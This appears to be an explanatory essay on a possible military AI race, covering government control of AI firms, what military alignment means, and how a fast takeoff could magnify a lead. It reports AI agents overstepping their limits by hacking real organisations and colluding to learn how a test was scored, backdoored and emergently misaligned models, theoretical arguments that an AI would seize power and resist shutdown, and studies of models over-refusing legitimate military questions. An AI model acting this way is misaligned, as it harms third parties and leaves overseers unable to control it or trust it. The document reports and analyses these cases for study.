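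It's not entirely clear what the Pentagon objects to. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that the company ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, far more than the two exceptions Anthropic describes. OpenAI, which has a deal with the Pentagon, says its contracts also forbid mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If that is accurate, the Pentagon can accept roughly these limits, and its dispute with Anthropic may be more about who interprets them, or about the company's public criticism. The exact wording of the contracts could also explain the difference.

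By 1 May, the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. One company's refusal was expensive for that company and inconvenient for the military, but it did not stop the military from getting advanced AI. A developer's limits would probably hold only if its main competitors insisted on them too.

### Export controls and security requirements

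Export controls let a government decide who abroad may buy advanced chips or use a powerful model. They give the government a way to slow a rival down, but companies lose customers as a result. Since October 2022, the US government has used them mainly on chips and chip-making equipment. The Trump administration has repeatedly changed which Nvidia chips China may buy, and Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, calls its policy "incoherent".

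In June 2026 the Commerce Department reportedly used the same power on finished models. It ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model for the general public. Anthropic switched both off for all customers in response. The controls ended 18 days later. Because an export rule can also take a model off the domestic market, as it did here, this power gives the government considerable control over when a company can release a model, even at home.

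Security requirements are rules for how a company protects its work, such as by checking the backgrounds of staff or isolating computers. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are the most valuable thing to protect because anyone who steals them can run a copy. The requirements give the state some assurance that it will not lose its lead to a rival through leaks, but they make the company work more slowly and less openly, and it may have to turn away foreign researchers.

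The United States has few binding national security rules for AI companies. An executive order of June 2026 put the NSA in charge of government testing of advanced models, but participation is voluntary. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin suggests that the Congress elected in November could forbid companies to train more powerful models until they have secured their weights. He thinks it "entirely possible" that China is already stealing American weights, but he does not document a theft.

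### Compulsion, a national project and nationalisation

The main American law for compelling companies is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make a company accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. Anthropic said in February that the Pentagon had threatened both to use the act to force the removal of its safeguards and to label the company a security risk. It pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since the Pentagon would be treating Claude as both essential to national security and a danger to it. The Pentagon chose the label, so no court has decided whether the act could force a developer to change a model or its terms.

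The best-known proposal for a state-led effort came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to advise it. In 2024 the commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. The comparison is slightly misleading, because the commission's more specific suggestions would have left the work to private companies. It suggested long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for the industry when materials are scarce. In a more literal Manhattan Project, the state would choose the research goals and keep the results secret, and companies would either become contractors or lose their best engineers and chips to the project. Congress does not have to follow the commission's advice, and the United States has no publicly known project like this.

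Nationalisation gives the state the model weights, the data centres and the power to appoint managers. American law makes nationalisation difficult. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The government would also have to compensate the owners. Anthropic alone raised $81.3 billion by selling only part of the company when it listed on the stock market in November 2026. Engineers could also resign, which would make an AI laboratory worth much less, so governments have good reasons to try cheaper methods first.

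### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, the heads of six leading technology companies, including Anthropic, signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Trump. They promised to monitor their models' abilities, hire outside auditors and set up an independent committee to oversee those doing the checks. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. In early December the companies met government officials to discuss next steps. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, they plan to have their internal teams and auditors in place by the end of the year, and the committee is supposed to meet by 31 January 2027.

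Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. "Super Intelligence" here just means AI, because he had just ordered agencies to use the term instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force with Michael from the Pentagon and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office.

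The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the government's role should be, so its report is due in February 2027. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the group will also review how companies report breaches and other incidents, and recommend better responses under the government's existing powers. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) says the group started work in mid-October by telling AI laboratories to report incidents.

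So far this is a coordinating group, with no publicly announced power to tell a company what to build. But Trump chose the head of the intelligence agencies to lead it rather than a science adviser or a regulator, and Clayton makes its purpose sound like winning a race. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the risk of not being first is high", particularly because of adversaries. If the February report recommends binding security rules or a larger role for the Pentagon, the group will look more like the first stage of state control.

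### China's plans and its use of civilian companies

The Chinese government could take control of AI companies more easily than the American government could. A 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, the government encourages civilian companies and universities to share technology with the armed forces. The People's Liberation Army publishes some of its purchases, which show that it buys AI from many young private firms as well as from the large state arms manufacturers. A Chinese AI company probably would not sue the defence ministry over the company's terms of service, or win even part of the case if it did.

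Governments don't always use the power they have, and the evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence is mixed. In 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, which American defence officials took as a challenge. American experts now estimate that China's best models may be only about six months behind American ones. Chinese hackers have also broken into American communications and infrastructure networks, so China clearly competes hard in areas where AI would help it. All of this is consistent with a race to superintelligence, but also with an ordinary wish for wealth and power. A country can build excellent models without intending to put a superintelligence under military command.

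Other evidence supports Rendall and colleagues' doubts about such a race. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about spreading existing AI through industry, public services and daily life. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download, including Americans. The government would probably stop this if it saw those models as the basis of a decisive strategic advantage. China is also several years behind in making the most advanced chips, so an open sprint would depend on the area where it is weakest.

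The lack of public evidence doesn't rule out a secret Chinese project to build superintelligence, because China would hide one if it could. However, a serious attempt would need enormous data centres, a great deal of electricity and many of the country's best researchers, which are difficult to hide from foreign intelligence agencies for long. It is well established that the Chinese military uses civilian AI, but the claim that China is racing to build superintelligence is still mostly an inference about what its leaders might want.

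### Was AI tied to national security from the start?

The Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, funded much of the early academic work on AI from the 1960s, but private companies paid for most of the recent advances and built them for commercial customers. This history only partly supports the idea that AI has always been a security technology, which would make the military race scenario easier to believe.

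For now, the Pentagon is a small customer of an AI industry that it did not create. Its budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Anthropic's stock market listing raised about 45 times the 2024 figure. Military requests have grown since then, but the newer totals are hard to compare because the $13.4 billion request for fiscal 2026 combined AI with autonomy, and most of it was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles.

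Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues (2026) argue that technology companies did much to persuade many people in Washington that AI is a contest with China. The Transformer article, by one of the colleagues, sets out their evidence. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, under pressure from senators over Facebook's handling of personal data, warned that restrictions on facial recognition would leave Americans behind Chinese competitors. In 2021 a commission led by Eric Schmidt, with many members from the industry, called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI. Palantir and Scale AI, which supplies data for training models, pressed for bigger military AI budgets to counter China, and both won large defence contracts. After Trump's inauguration in 2025, Scale AI's chief executive bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America "must win the AI war".

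The same story about China has supported opposite policies. Under President Biden it helped to justify tight controls on chip exports, which some technology companies and foundations favoured. Under Trump it became an argument for loosening regulation. Because it can support either policy, it is probably better evidence of what its users wanted than of what China was doing.

Still, a self-interested claim can be true, as when a company that sells smoke alarms warns people about fires. The Transformer article accepts that some of those who spread the story sincerely believe it. It also notes that Jason Matheny, one of the officials linked to the chip controls, had earlier worked at Oxford researching threats to humanity's survival, so his concern probably came from something other than profit. To judge the claim, it helps to look for evidence from people with nothing to sell, and to separate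 two ideas that the slogan about a race combines.

There is fairly good independent evidence that advanced AI matters a great deal to national security. The NSA kept testing Mythos even though its own department had blacklisted the company that made it, which suggests that the agency did not consider the product mere hype. The evidence that China is racing to build a superintelligence before the United States does is much weaker. American companies and officials have often made this claim but have seldom supported it with evidence.

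The most capable models already exist inside companies that earn most of their money outside defence, so a defence ministry in a hurry would be more likely to take over a commercial system than to build its own. It would inherit the company's training methods, the system's built-in refusals, and any flaws the company had not found.

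## What it means for an AI to be aligned to military objectives

A defence ministry that takes over a commercial AI system has to decide what the system should be loyal to. The ministry might want an AI that obeys its commander, one that obeys only lawful orders, one that pursues a stated aim such as deterrence, or one that shares the values of the state. "Aligned to military objectives" can mean any of these. The four systems would often act the same way, for example by shooting down a missile heading for their own capital, but they would behave differently in harder cases.

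### One order, four systems

Suppose a general tells an AI system to "stop the enemy's missiles". The enemy has 40 mobile launchers, 39 in a forest and one beside a hospital. It hasn't fired any missiles, and some of them may carry nuclear warheads.

A military AI is intent-aligned, in Christiano's sense, if it tries to do what its operator wants. Suppose the operator is a general, who might want it to intercept missiles in flight or to destroy the launchers before they fire. His earlier orders suggest that he wants all 40 launchers destroyed, including the one beside the hospital, so the system plans those strikes. If it is unsure what he wants, it checks with him, but it doesn't check whether he has the authority to start a war.

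A system that obeys only lawful orders checks whether the general is allowed to give the order. His country's rules of engagement, which tell its forces when and how they may use force, might allow a strike only if the enemy has attacked or is clearly about to. Even then, the law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The system might hit the 39 launchers in the forest and wait for the last one to move away from the hospital. It refuses if the general insists on hitting that launcher now, while the hospital is full.

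A system built for deterrence might not fire at all. Its aim is to keep the enemy from ever launching, and an enemy that has just lost 39 launchers may fire the fortieth while it still can. The system might instead tell the enemy that it has found every launcher. But the same aim could also lead it to threaten the enemy's cities, or to hide a flaw in its own country's arsenal from a president who might let it slip. It would also disobey the general whenever obeying him seemed likely to weaken deterrence.

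A system with the state's values would act differently depending on the state. If the state cares most about its citizens' safety and government by elected representatives, the system might urge the general to wait for the legislature to decide. If it cares most about keeping its ruling party in power, the system might destroy all 40 launchers and then attack the enemy's capital, even though the general never asked for that attack. Someone also has to decide what the state's values are, and the values in its constitution may differ from those of its ruling party or of most of its citizens.

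O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, similarly distinguish intent alignment from value alignment, which gives an AI moral limits that its principal cannot override. They treat alignment to law as an alternative source of limits. In their view, law has several advantages over morality here, because elected legislatures pass it, people broadly agree on which documents contain it, and courts can settle disputes about what it means.

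To learn which of the four kinds of system it has, an army would have to test it with orders that the four would respond to differently, such as the general's. It would also need to know beforehand how it wanted the system to respond.

### Why military aims are hard to specify

In their 2019 book chapter *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger argue that military aims are simple. They claim that military goals are relatively easy to measure, because a war ends in a win or a loss and the resources each side controls give a rough idea of progress. They admit that this measure is much less certain than money is in business.

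Aligning an AI to military objectives may be hard because success in war is often hard to measure. The Prussian strategist Carl von Clausewitz distinguished total war, which aims to crush the enemy, from war for limited aims, which tries to change the enemy's will. Winning and losing are fairly clear in a total war, but less so in a limited one. A government might want its neighbour to stop shelling a border town, but not to collapse and leave its nuclear weapons unguarded. Deterrence is even harder to measure, because success means that nothing happens. A year without an attack might mean that deterrence worked or that the enemy never planned to attack.

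Substitute measures can go badly wrong. In Vietnam, American commanders judged progress partly by counting enemy dead, which encouraged units to inflate their counts and report dead civilians as fighters. An AI that has learned to maximise such a count would have the same incentive.

Unlike a factory robot, a military AI also has to achieve its objectives against an opponent who is trying to stop it. If it learns to spot launchers under camouflage nets, the enemy may move them into road tunnels. The enemy can also deceive the AI, perhaps by sending false radio signals that make milk lorries look like launchers. Rendall and colleagues point to extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate today's most advanced models.

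Real wars provide little training data. An AI can play millions of games of Go against itself, but no two nuclear-armed great powers have ever fought a full-scale war. Simulated wars contain only what their designers thought to include, and Turchin and Denkenberger note that armies have often won real wars by breaking what seemed to be the rules. Rendall and colleagues cite the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne, who thinks an AI built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided, though developers can't test this against the real crisis.

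Orders can also conflict. Suppose a navy tells an AI system to protect a convoy, avoid escalation and stay out of neutral waters, and an enemy submarine in neutral waters prepares to fire on the convoy. A human captain would weigh the orders, draw on years of training and perhaps call an admiral. If the system has only ten seconds to act, someone must have ranked the orders in advance, which isn't possible for every situation.

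### Law-following AI

Law offers one way to rank some of these demands. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to their principals only within the law. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders, and would also refuse to carry out lawful orders by illegal means. They call the alternative an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its principal and breaks the law whenever that serves the principal's interests overall.

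Their military example is set in 2032. President Palmer is losing an election, and through one of her AI advisers she secretly orders a team of military cyber agents to assassinate her opponent. Human officers might refuse such an order out of conscience or fear of prison. An AI henchman has neither reason to refuse, and would hold back only if the killing was likely to get the president into trouble. Soldiers' refusals also hinder leaders who want to seize power, so replacing soldiers with henchmen would remove some protection against a coup.

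Earlier legal scholars mostly imagined translating a few laws into computer code. O'Keefe and his co-authors think this is no longer necessary, because AI systems can now read laws and reason about them in ordinary language. An agent could look up the relevant statute, track changes to it and consult human lawyers in hard cases. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues says that an OpenAI model got no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while a later one earned several A+ grades in 2025.

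But a military system would have to establish the facts, which a law exam supplies. It might have 20 seconds to decide whether the man on a roof is carrying a rocket launcher or a drainpipe. Judges have also decided relatively few cases on how many civilian deaths are excessive, so the system would have less precedent to go on than it would in tax law.

Critics have raised problems with the proposal itself. Participants at the workshop pointed out that people often dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits. They also asked whether a law-following AI should follow a law's text or its purpose. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people may not cover actions that become harmful only at superhuman speed or scale. Many laws also depend on what the accused intended, and it isn't clear how to apply intent to an AI. O'Keefe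 and colleagues believe courts and legislators have several workable ways to deal with this, but haven't settled on one.

Another critique, *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), objects that advanced AI systems are not code in the usual sense and that no one can reduce their behaviour to fixed rules. This is a good reason to distrust any promise that an AI will never break the law. It is a weaker objection to the proposal itself, which doesn't rely on fixed rules and could still be worthwhile if law-following agents broke the law much less often than henchmen would.

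Law-following AI would do less to restrain the race between states. A government can lawfully build a huge arsenal, keep its research secret and threaten to retaliate if attacked. In a secret programme, the government's own lawyers might make the final decision on what the law allows. An AI that would never carry out an illegal order, such as murdering a presidential candidate, might still help its government take lawful steps that frighten a rival into war.

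Competition also makes the proposal harder to adopt. O'Keefe and his co-authors acknowledge that principals will see every legal limit as an obstacle to their goals. They expect governments to feel pressure to use AI agents because foreign competitors will, and they see law-following design as a way to do so without giving up the rule of law. A general who believes that the enemy uses AI agents that break the law for their principals may not want to accept legal limits on his own.

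### How often models refuse military tasks

Soldiers' more immediate complaint is that a tool that can refuse may do so when they need it. This worry was also part of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* that military work is violent and that soldiers have to understand terrorist tactics to defend themselves against them. An AI that treats every question about violence or terrorism as a sign of bad intentions will, they argue, fail soldiers when they are in danger.

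FitzGerald and colleagues asked US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, to write 221 questions that were realistic and common in military work but likely to make an AI refuse. The team put the questions to 31 public models. DeepSeek R1 refused least often, at 25.8 per cent, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite most often, at 98.2 per cent. Claude 4.5 Opus refused 45.1 per cent and GPT 5.2 refused 95.2 per cent. Some models dodged questions by changing the subject or giving a vague answer.

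The company behind the study, EdgeRunner AI, makes military models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary ones are unsuitable. But it also reported that one of its own military models, an open OpenAI model given extra training on military subjects, refused 96.7 per cent of the questions, almost exactly as often as the original. The company then altered the model to refuse less, and found that getting close to zero refusals made it clearly worse at other tasks. It recommends building military models without the training that causes these refusals, while keeping other safety behaviour.

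*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the US military's ethics regulation. One question concerned a strike likely to kill 15 civilians, and the correct answer was that it may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1 to 95.4 per cent. The models rarely refused to answer, and there were far fewer refusals than in the earlier test.

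The difference between the two sets of questions probably explains most of the gap. Johns and colleagues removed violent material from their questions, while the veterans chose questions they expected models to refuse. Neither study therefore measures how often a model would refuse in an ordinary day's work at a headquarters. Both studies tested public versions of the models, and a version made for the military might refuse less often.

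Still, the results suggest that models often refuse because of a subject or a word rather than because a request is illegal. Johns and colleagues found that terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger refusals in two models, even though the questions were about following the rules. FitzGerald and colleagues consider all of the veterans' questions legitimate. A model that refuses lawful requests because they sound violent might also accept an unlawful one phrased in polite administrative language. Soldiers would then be unable to rely on the model, and it would do little to protect civilians.

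A model can also know the law without obeying it. Even the best models in the *ARMOR 2025* test got about one question in 20 wrong, with only three answers to choose from and nobody pressing them to pick an illegal one. Many of the models tested were small or older, so newer ones may do better. A more useful test would give a model an unlawful order from a senior officer in the middle of a long operation and see whether it obeyed.

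### Why a benevolent system might want weapons

Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an AI could acquire military aims even if its makers wanted something peaceful. They have in mind a self-improving system with global goals, such as protecting everyone from disease and violence.

Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an AI must either lose or temporarily take on military goals, because other people and AI systems could get in its way. A rival state might switch it off or build a second AI with different goals. The AI can't protect anyone if it no longer exists, so it has a reason to seek the power to defeat these rivals. If it doesn't arm itself, a less scrupulous AI may win.

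Two AI systems might arm against each other even if both were benevolent. Each could offer to show its source code as proof of its goals, but the code might be fake, so the other would have reason to prepare for a lie. This is the security dilemma between machines instead of governments. An early system might also lack the time or intelligence to find a plan that killed no one, and might sacrifice some lives for what it expected to be a much greater good. Once armed, it might never disarm, because it could always imagine a new enemy. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this to the Soviet Union, which promised workers a better life and spent enormous sums on its army.

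The word "must" is too strong. Costa Rica abolished its army after its 1948 civil war and has survived with help from allies and international agreements. A peaceful AI might also rely on protection from others, but someone would still have to be strong enough to provide it. The argument also applies best to systems with worldwide goals of their own. An AI that only carries out a hospital's instructions has much less reason to acquire missiles. And if several systems are evenly matched, they may bargain rather than fight a war that any of them could lose. Turchin and Denkenberger themselves suggest alternatives, including an international ban and a limited AI under joint control that would stop anyone from building a dangerous one.

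Their argument is more convincing as a warning about people. The owners of an AI perfectly aligned with them may use it to seek power over their rivals, for the same reasons a benevolent AI might. Turchin and Denkenberger also think obedient AI would have an advantage in a race. A disobedient AI would have to escape its makers while improving itself, whereas an obedient one would have their help. This supports the military race scenario's assumption that the leading AI would be obedient, at least early on. They add that it could still turn on its makers after winning.

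### Can obedience be assumed?

Experiments have shown that training an AI to do one harmful thing can change its behaviour much more widely. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave malicious advice. The original model gave no such answers to the same questions.

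In one variation of the coding experiment, the training examples made clear that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class, and the broader misbehaviour largely disappeared. The code was just as flawed, but writing it no longer meant harming the user. Military training might therefore be fairly safe if it consistently presents force as lawful and necessary, but more dangerous if the examples reward deceiving superiors or hiding civilian deaths. The experiment does not show that teaching an AI to plan air strikes will make it betray its own side.

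In another version, Betley and colleagues trained a model that misbehaved only when the question contained a particular phrase. The model would have seemed normal to testers who didn't know the phrase. Such damage may be easier to repair than to find, though. OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred harmless training examples were enough to restore good behaviour in a model of this kind.

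Outside such experiments, AI agents went beyond their instructions several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test would be scored. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

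In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to the systems and actions its instructions allowed.

These incidents look more like excessive zeal than rebellion. In the Hugging Face case, the agents were asked to do well at hacking and hacked a target that was off limits. Similarly, a military system told to stop an enemy's missiles might break into a neutral country's satellites to find them. Its commander might be pleased at first, but the neutral country could treat the intrusion as an act of war.

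The incidents don't show that military AI is bound to behave like this. Several happened in tests that encouraged hacking, and OpenAI noticed the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it. An army can also limit what a system can access, or require a person to approve each attack. But these precautions take time, and they work less well if the system has to act in seconds or is better at hacking than the people who built its restrictions.

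The military race scenario doesn't require an AI that obeys perfectly, since leaders will use a system they trust enough. But small failure rates can matter a great deal at the speed and scale of AI. If a military runs 10,000 cyber operations a day and its AI oversteps its orders in one out of every thousand, about ten operations a day will be unauthorised. The rival government will see the intrusions but have no reliable way to tell which were ordered.

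## How a fast takeoff could turn a small lead into military dominance

In an ordinary arms race, a lead of a few months rarely matters. If one country introduces a better tank in March and its rival introduces a similar one in July, the balance of power hardly changes. The premise of the military race scenario is that a fast takeoff would make a four-month lead far more valuable.

Some simple arithmetic shows how that could happen. Suppose AI in two countries improves along the same path, and one country is L months ahead. If ability doubles every D months, the leader's ability divided by the follower's is:

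2^(L/D)

| Ability doubles every | Four-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 64 times |

Even if the follower makes no mistakes and stays exactly four months behind, the gap in capability can grow from trivial to enormous, because four months contain more progress as AI development accelerates.

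The formula's result depends on how ability is measured. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the same progress can look exponential on one scale and steady on another. Chess programs have improved roughly steadily in Elo points, the usual chess rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a player of fixed strength. "Sixteen times better" therefore has no fixed military meaning. The ratio makes most sense when it compares things that can be counted, such as the number of human researchers who could do the same work as the AI. A country with the equivalent of 16 million researchers has a clear advantage over one with a million, but nobody knows how much sooner it would invent a new torpedo.

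The formula also leaves out theft. If spies copy the leader's model weights, the follower's lag shrinks to the time it needs to get the stolen model running, and the remaining gap depends mostly on who has more chips. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner warns that whoever stole a copy of an automated AI researcher could start their own intelligence explosion, and might finish first by taking fewer precautions. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

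Growth may also reach a ceiling. Suppose the leader's AI doubles every month for six months and then stops improving, and the follower's AI follows the same path four months later. The leader is 16 times ahead after four months and keeps that lead until the end of the sixth. The follower then catches up, so the leader is only four times ahead after eight months and the two are level after ten. The leader is at least four times ahead for about six months, which is useful only if it can do something decisive in that time. Ord notes that an intelligence explosion might stall well below the limits of what is possible, and two countries' explosions could stall at different levels.

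### Why growth might speed up or fade

The table holds the doubling time fixed, but in an intelligence explosion it would shrink. Economists often model this with an equation for how fast ability, A, increases:

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here k is a constant, and r measures how strongly today's ability speeds up further progress. If r is less than 1, each doubling of ability takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, the doubling time stays the same. If r is more than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the model's ability reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects ability to become literally infinite, but such a curve might fit real progress for a time.

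Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, and his colleagues use a version of this model to study what many writers call a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own efficiency while the supply of chips stays roughly constant. As Ord describes it, AI that is twice as efficient gives a laboratory twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. In this model:

r = 1 + λ − β

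λ measures how much adding researchers increases research output. It is at most 1, and usually less, because people or AI systems working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the last. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the last.

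Ord thinks equations like this make the most extreme growth look too easy. They treat improvement as continuous, but in practice it comes in steps. An AI works out a better training method, the laboratory trains a new model with it, and only then can the new model start looking for the next improvement. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. He proves that ability can reach infinity by a definite date only if generation times shrink towards zero so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period, however large the gain from each step. The gains must also add up to more than any limit.

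An example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows how AI progress could accelerate in theory. Suppose AI researchers need two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord expects real feedback loops to reach a minimum cycle time long before that. A new chip-making technology can take decades to develop, and a new training method takes months. An AI might rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but such changes would probably run out quickly if the model itself stayed the same.

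Ord therefore finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI takes over the research, settle at a very fast but constant rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally level off. This would still be fast enough for the military race scenario, which needs a doubling time of perhaps a month, not infinite growth. The value of a lead depends heavily on the minimum generation time. A four-month lead gives a country one extra trip around a four-month loop, but about 120 around a one-day loop. Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times, which would also help officials estimate what a lead is worth.

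More hardware and better software can both increase the number of AI workers. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the computing power available for running AI was growing about 2.5 times a year, and that the cost of running a model of a given quality was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would let the number of AI workers grow 25-fold a year, doubling about every 2.6 months. At that rate, a country with a four-month lead would have about three times as many AI researchers as its rival. Human research effort grows less than 5 per cent a year.

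Those trends depended on rapidly growing investment and can't continue indefinitely. Forethought expected training runs to grow roughly another 10,000-fold before they ran short of electricity or hit other limits. It also thought an industrial explosion would probably follow, in which AI makes industry grow much faster. If robots could build power stations, chip factories and more robots, some of the limits on AI would loosen. But buildings and machines take longer to copy than software, so a leader would probably see the effects of a software explosion first.

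### How strong the feedback is now

AI companies already use AI to improve AI, but that alone doesn't amount to an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by nine economists, distinguishes ordinary feedback from "self-sustaining acceleration". Most technologies have some feedback, as when engineers use computers to design better computers. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if AI can keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or computing power for training. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough, progress could slow even in a laboratory where AI does all the research.

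Two of the nine work at METR, which evaluates AI systems. In a METR note (2026), they explain that AI has improved rapidly for five years and that they want to know whether to expect even faster progress.

Some measures suggest the feedback is growing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. It also says the length of the tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every four months. METR measures this length by how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the AI completes in half of its attempts. At this pace, a side with a six-month lead would have AI that can handle tasks nearly three times as long as its rival's can.

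Neither figure measures research ability directly. A programmer who lets Claude write most of the code may still decide which experiment to run and what the result means. Ord also points out that an AI with an infinite score on METR's test would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in the test, but could still learn more slowly than a person or lack originality. METR's longest current tasks take a person about 16 hours, so the test can't measure the strongest systems well.

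Other evidence suggests that AI has been doing the easier parts of the research. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot may clear the lower branches by itself but still be unable to reach the top of the tree. Similarly, a laboratory could get dozens of useful improvements from its AI and still need people for the most important ones.

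METR tested something similar using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that each further 1 per cent took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work, mostly spent on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models the highly optimised program from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 on computing, but they made only small contributions. The contest is narrow, and companies have since released stronger models, so the result may understate what AI can do. It is still a reasonable basis for caution about inferring explosive progress from the amount of code that AI writes.

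### How far apart the leaders and followers are

The gap between the best American and Chinese models is an estimated six months, which is a modest lead at the current pace of progress. If AI started doubling in ability every month and the gap stayed at six months, the leader's models would be 64 times as capable as its rival's.

It is easy to confuse comparisons between China and the United States with comparisons between open and closed models. CNAS (2026) contrasts China's increasingly capable open models with the closed ones that the most innovative American laboratories favour. A chart of the best open and closed models therefore partly reflects differences between the countries and partly what companies choose to publish. A Chinese company might publish a good model and keep a better one, and American companies test models internally before releasing them. The military balance would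 depend on the best systems each government could use, published or not, and public tests can't measure the gap between those systems.

A lead also shrinks faster if the leader publishes its model's weights. If a Chinese company publishes the world's best model, the American military can download it the same day, and China's only remaining advantage is its experience in building it. If an American company has the best model and keeps it closed, China has to steal it or develop its own. China may therefore need a larger technical lead than the United States to gain the same military advantage, at least while Chinese companies keep publishing their weights.

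The gap in computing power could last longer. Brookings, a Washington think tank, reports that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026 and have since raised that figure. Export controls also limit China's access to chips. Even a Chinese laboratory that knew every American secret might therefore be unable to run as many AI researchers as an American one.

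Aschenbrenner was less confident in 2024 that this would hold China back. He thought China could make good enough AI chips with older manufacturing methods and that electricity would be the main constraint on the largest data centres. China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. He thought better algorithms might give American laboratories an advantage equal to having ten or even a hundred times more computing power, but he expected China to steal them unless security improved.

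*AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), leaves open whether a country with ten times more AI computing power could make discoveries decisively faster. It finds that a few countries produce the most advanced models, although many groups are not far behind. It also notes that commercial data centres are of little use in a crisis if the government can't redirect them quickly, and proposes measuring how long a country would need to redirect its computing power to a national purpose. By that measure, a smaller Chinese system that already works closely with the army might be worth more than its size suggests.

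### From research to weapons

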